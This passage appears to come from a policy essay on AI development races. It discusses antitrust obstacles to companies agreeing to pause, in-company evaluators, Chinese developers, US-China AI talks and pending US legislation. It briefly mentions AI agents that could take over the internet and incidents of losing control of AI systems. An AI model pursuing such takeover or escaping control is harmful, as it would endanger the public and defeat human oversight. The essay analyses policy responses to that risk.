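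A Dutch case suggests that the court's view can lead to good results. Dutch supermarkets and farmers agreed to stop selling the cheapest, fastest-growing chickens and replace them with somewhat better-treated ones. In 2015 the competition authority objected that the plan would restrict competition without enough benefit to consumers. Five years later it found that the supermarkets, acting separately, had improved the chickens' lives by more than the agreement would have required. But shoppers could choose chickens by the welfare label on the packet, whereas chatbot subscribers cannot see whether the developer spent a week or six months looking for dangerous abilities. Most of the people at risk may not even be customers.

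Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself, and Fortune adds that they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. American law has long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would benefit them. The Staffordshire potters could not rely on a private agreement, and AI companies may not be allowed to make one, so the safest thing AI companies can do together is petition the government.

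Congress could remove the legal risk that competition law creates for companies that agree to slow down. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve agreements between competitors for national defence and protects those who take part from antitrust claims. In August 2020 the government used it to let makers of medical supplies coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States can remove this obstacle by itself, which is not true of the obstacles abroad.

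### Checking on competitors

Each company would also need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement. Amodei says the key to this is having evaluators inside the companies, like the officials whom regulators place in large banks. These evaluators could see whether a company was using a new model during its waiting period, which outsiders couldn't learn from the finished product. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

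Bank supervision suggests that outside evaluators could get access to AI companies, but access may not be enough to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly. The same could happen to AI evaluators who lack the power to stop a training run. It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 showed.

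Companies that never joined an agreement are harder to constrain. Amodei concedes that self-regulation cannot work alone because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Amazon, Microsoft and all Chinese developers stayed out of the White House accord. An American law would bind Amazon and Microsoft but not the Chinese companies, and it might not bind an American company that moved its research abroad.

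If the rules don't cover Chinese companies, how much of its lead the United States loses depends on how long the rules delay American companies. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its companies produce two much stronger models a year. If every 60-day wait set them back 60 days, they would lose four months a year to a rival that never waited, and their lead would last eighteen months. With 90-day waits, it would last about a year. The real loss should be smaller, because the companies could keep doing research with their people and older models, and Chinese developers would have less to distil.

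Amodei's answer to the problem, quoted by Stanton, is to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and stronger protection against theft and distillation. He thinks this would give Americans "the best of both worlds". It might preserve the American lead for some time, but it would also give China a reason to see American safety policy as part of an effort to hold it back, which would make a wider agreement harder to reach.

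### Has China agreed to anything?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. President Biden and Xi Jinping reached their agreement on nuclear weapons that November. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The two governments discussed AI again in July 2026, when Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

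The most practical result came in September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could be useful if the two governments are in a stag hunt, because either could use it to correct a false report that it had lost control of an AI system or secretly started a large project.

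No agreement between the two countries limits how capable their AI may become or how fast they may develop it. The claim that rules will not arrive in time has the most support here.

### Will the rules come soon enough?

Lawmakers have responded to AI fairly quickly by historical standards. California's law took effect about three years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas steamboats had been exploding for 36 years before Congress passed a law that worked. But AI is developing much faster than steamboats did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If his September estimate was right, agents capable of taking over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have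 an automated AI researcher.

Congress has drafted several AI bills but passed none of them. In June, two House members, one from each party, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their plan did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). The Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If Congress passed the override but weakened the other provisions, AI companies would face fewer rules than they do now.

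Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. The public policy scholar Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Another scholar, Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. A serious accident could also change minds quickly, as the *Moselle* explosion did in 1838, though a hurried law may be as weak as the one passed after that explosion.

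### Do requests for rules show that companies are stuck?

A company trapped in a race should want a rule that binds everyone, so the race premise would explain the 2026 appeals for such a rule. Leading companies could also make these appeals to protect their position, or to get credit for supporting a law they don't expect to pass.

The companies' record on particular laws is mixed. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The fund's supporters say they want one national standard instead of many state laws. That position is consistent, but New York's law required much less than Brockman's proposal would. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, and its plan would let the government block Anthropic's models. It is easier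 to believe that Anthropic feels stuck, though its October draft bill shows that it also wants to control how strict the rules are.

The existing laws show that governments can change what companies compete on. No large developer can now gain an advantage in California by keeping its safety framework secret, and none has left the state or the European market because of the rules. But publishing a framework is a small burden for a leading developer, so these laws do not yet show what happens when a rule requires companies to give up something they badly want. The June withdrawal did require Anthropic to give something up, and the company obeyed, but the withdrawal lasted nineteen days and applied to one company. No government has yet made all its leading developers wait for months while foreign rivals continued, as the more ambitious proposals would require.
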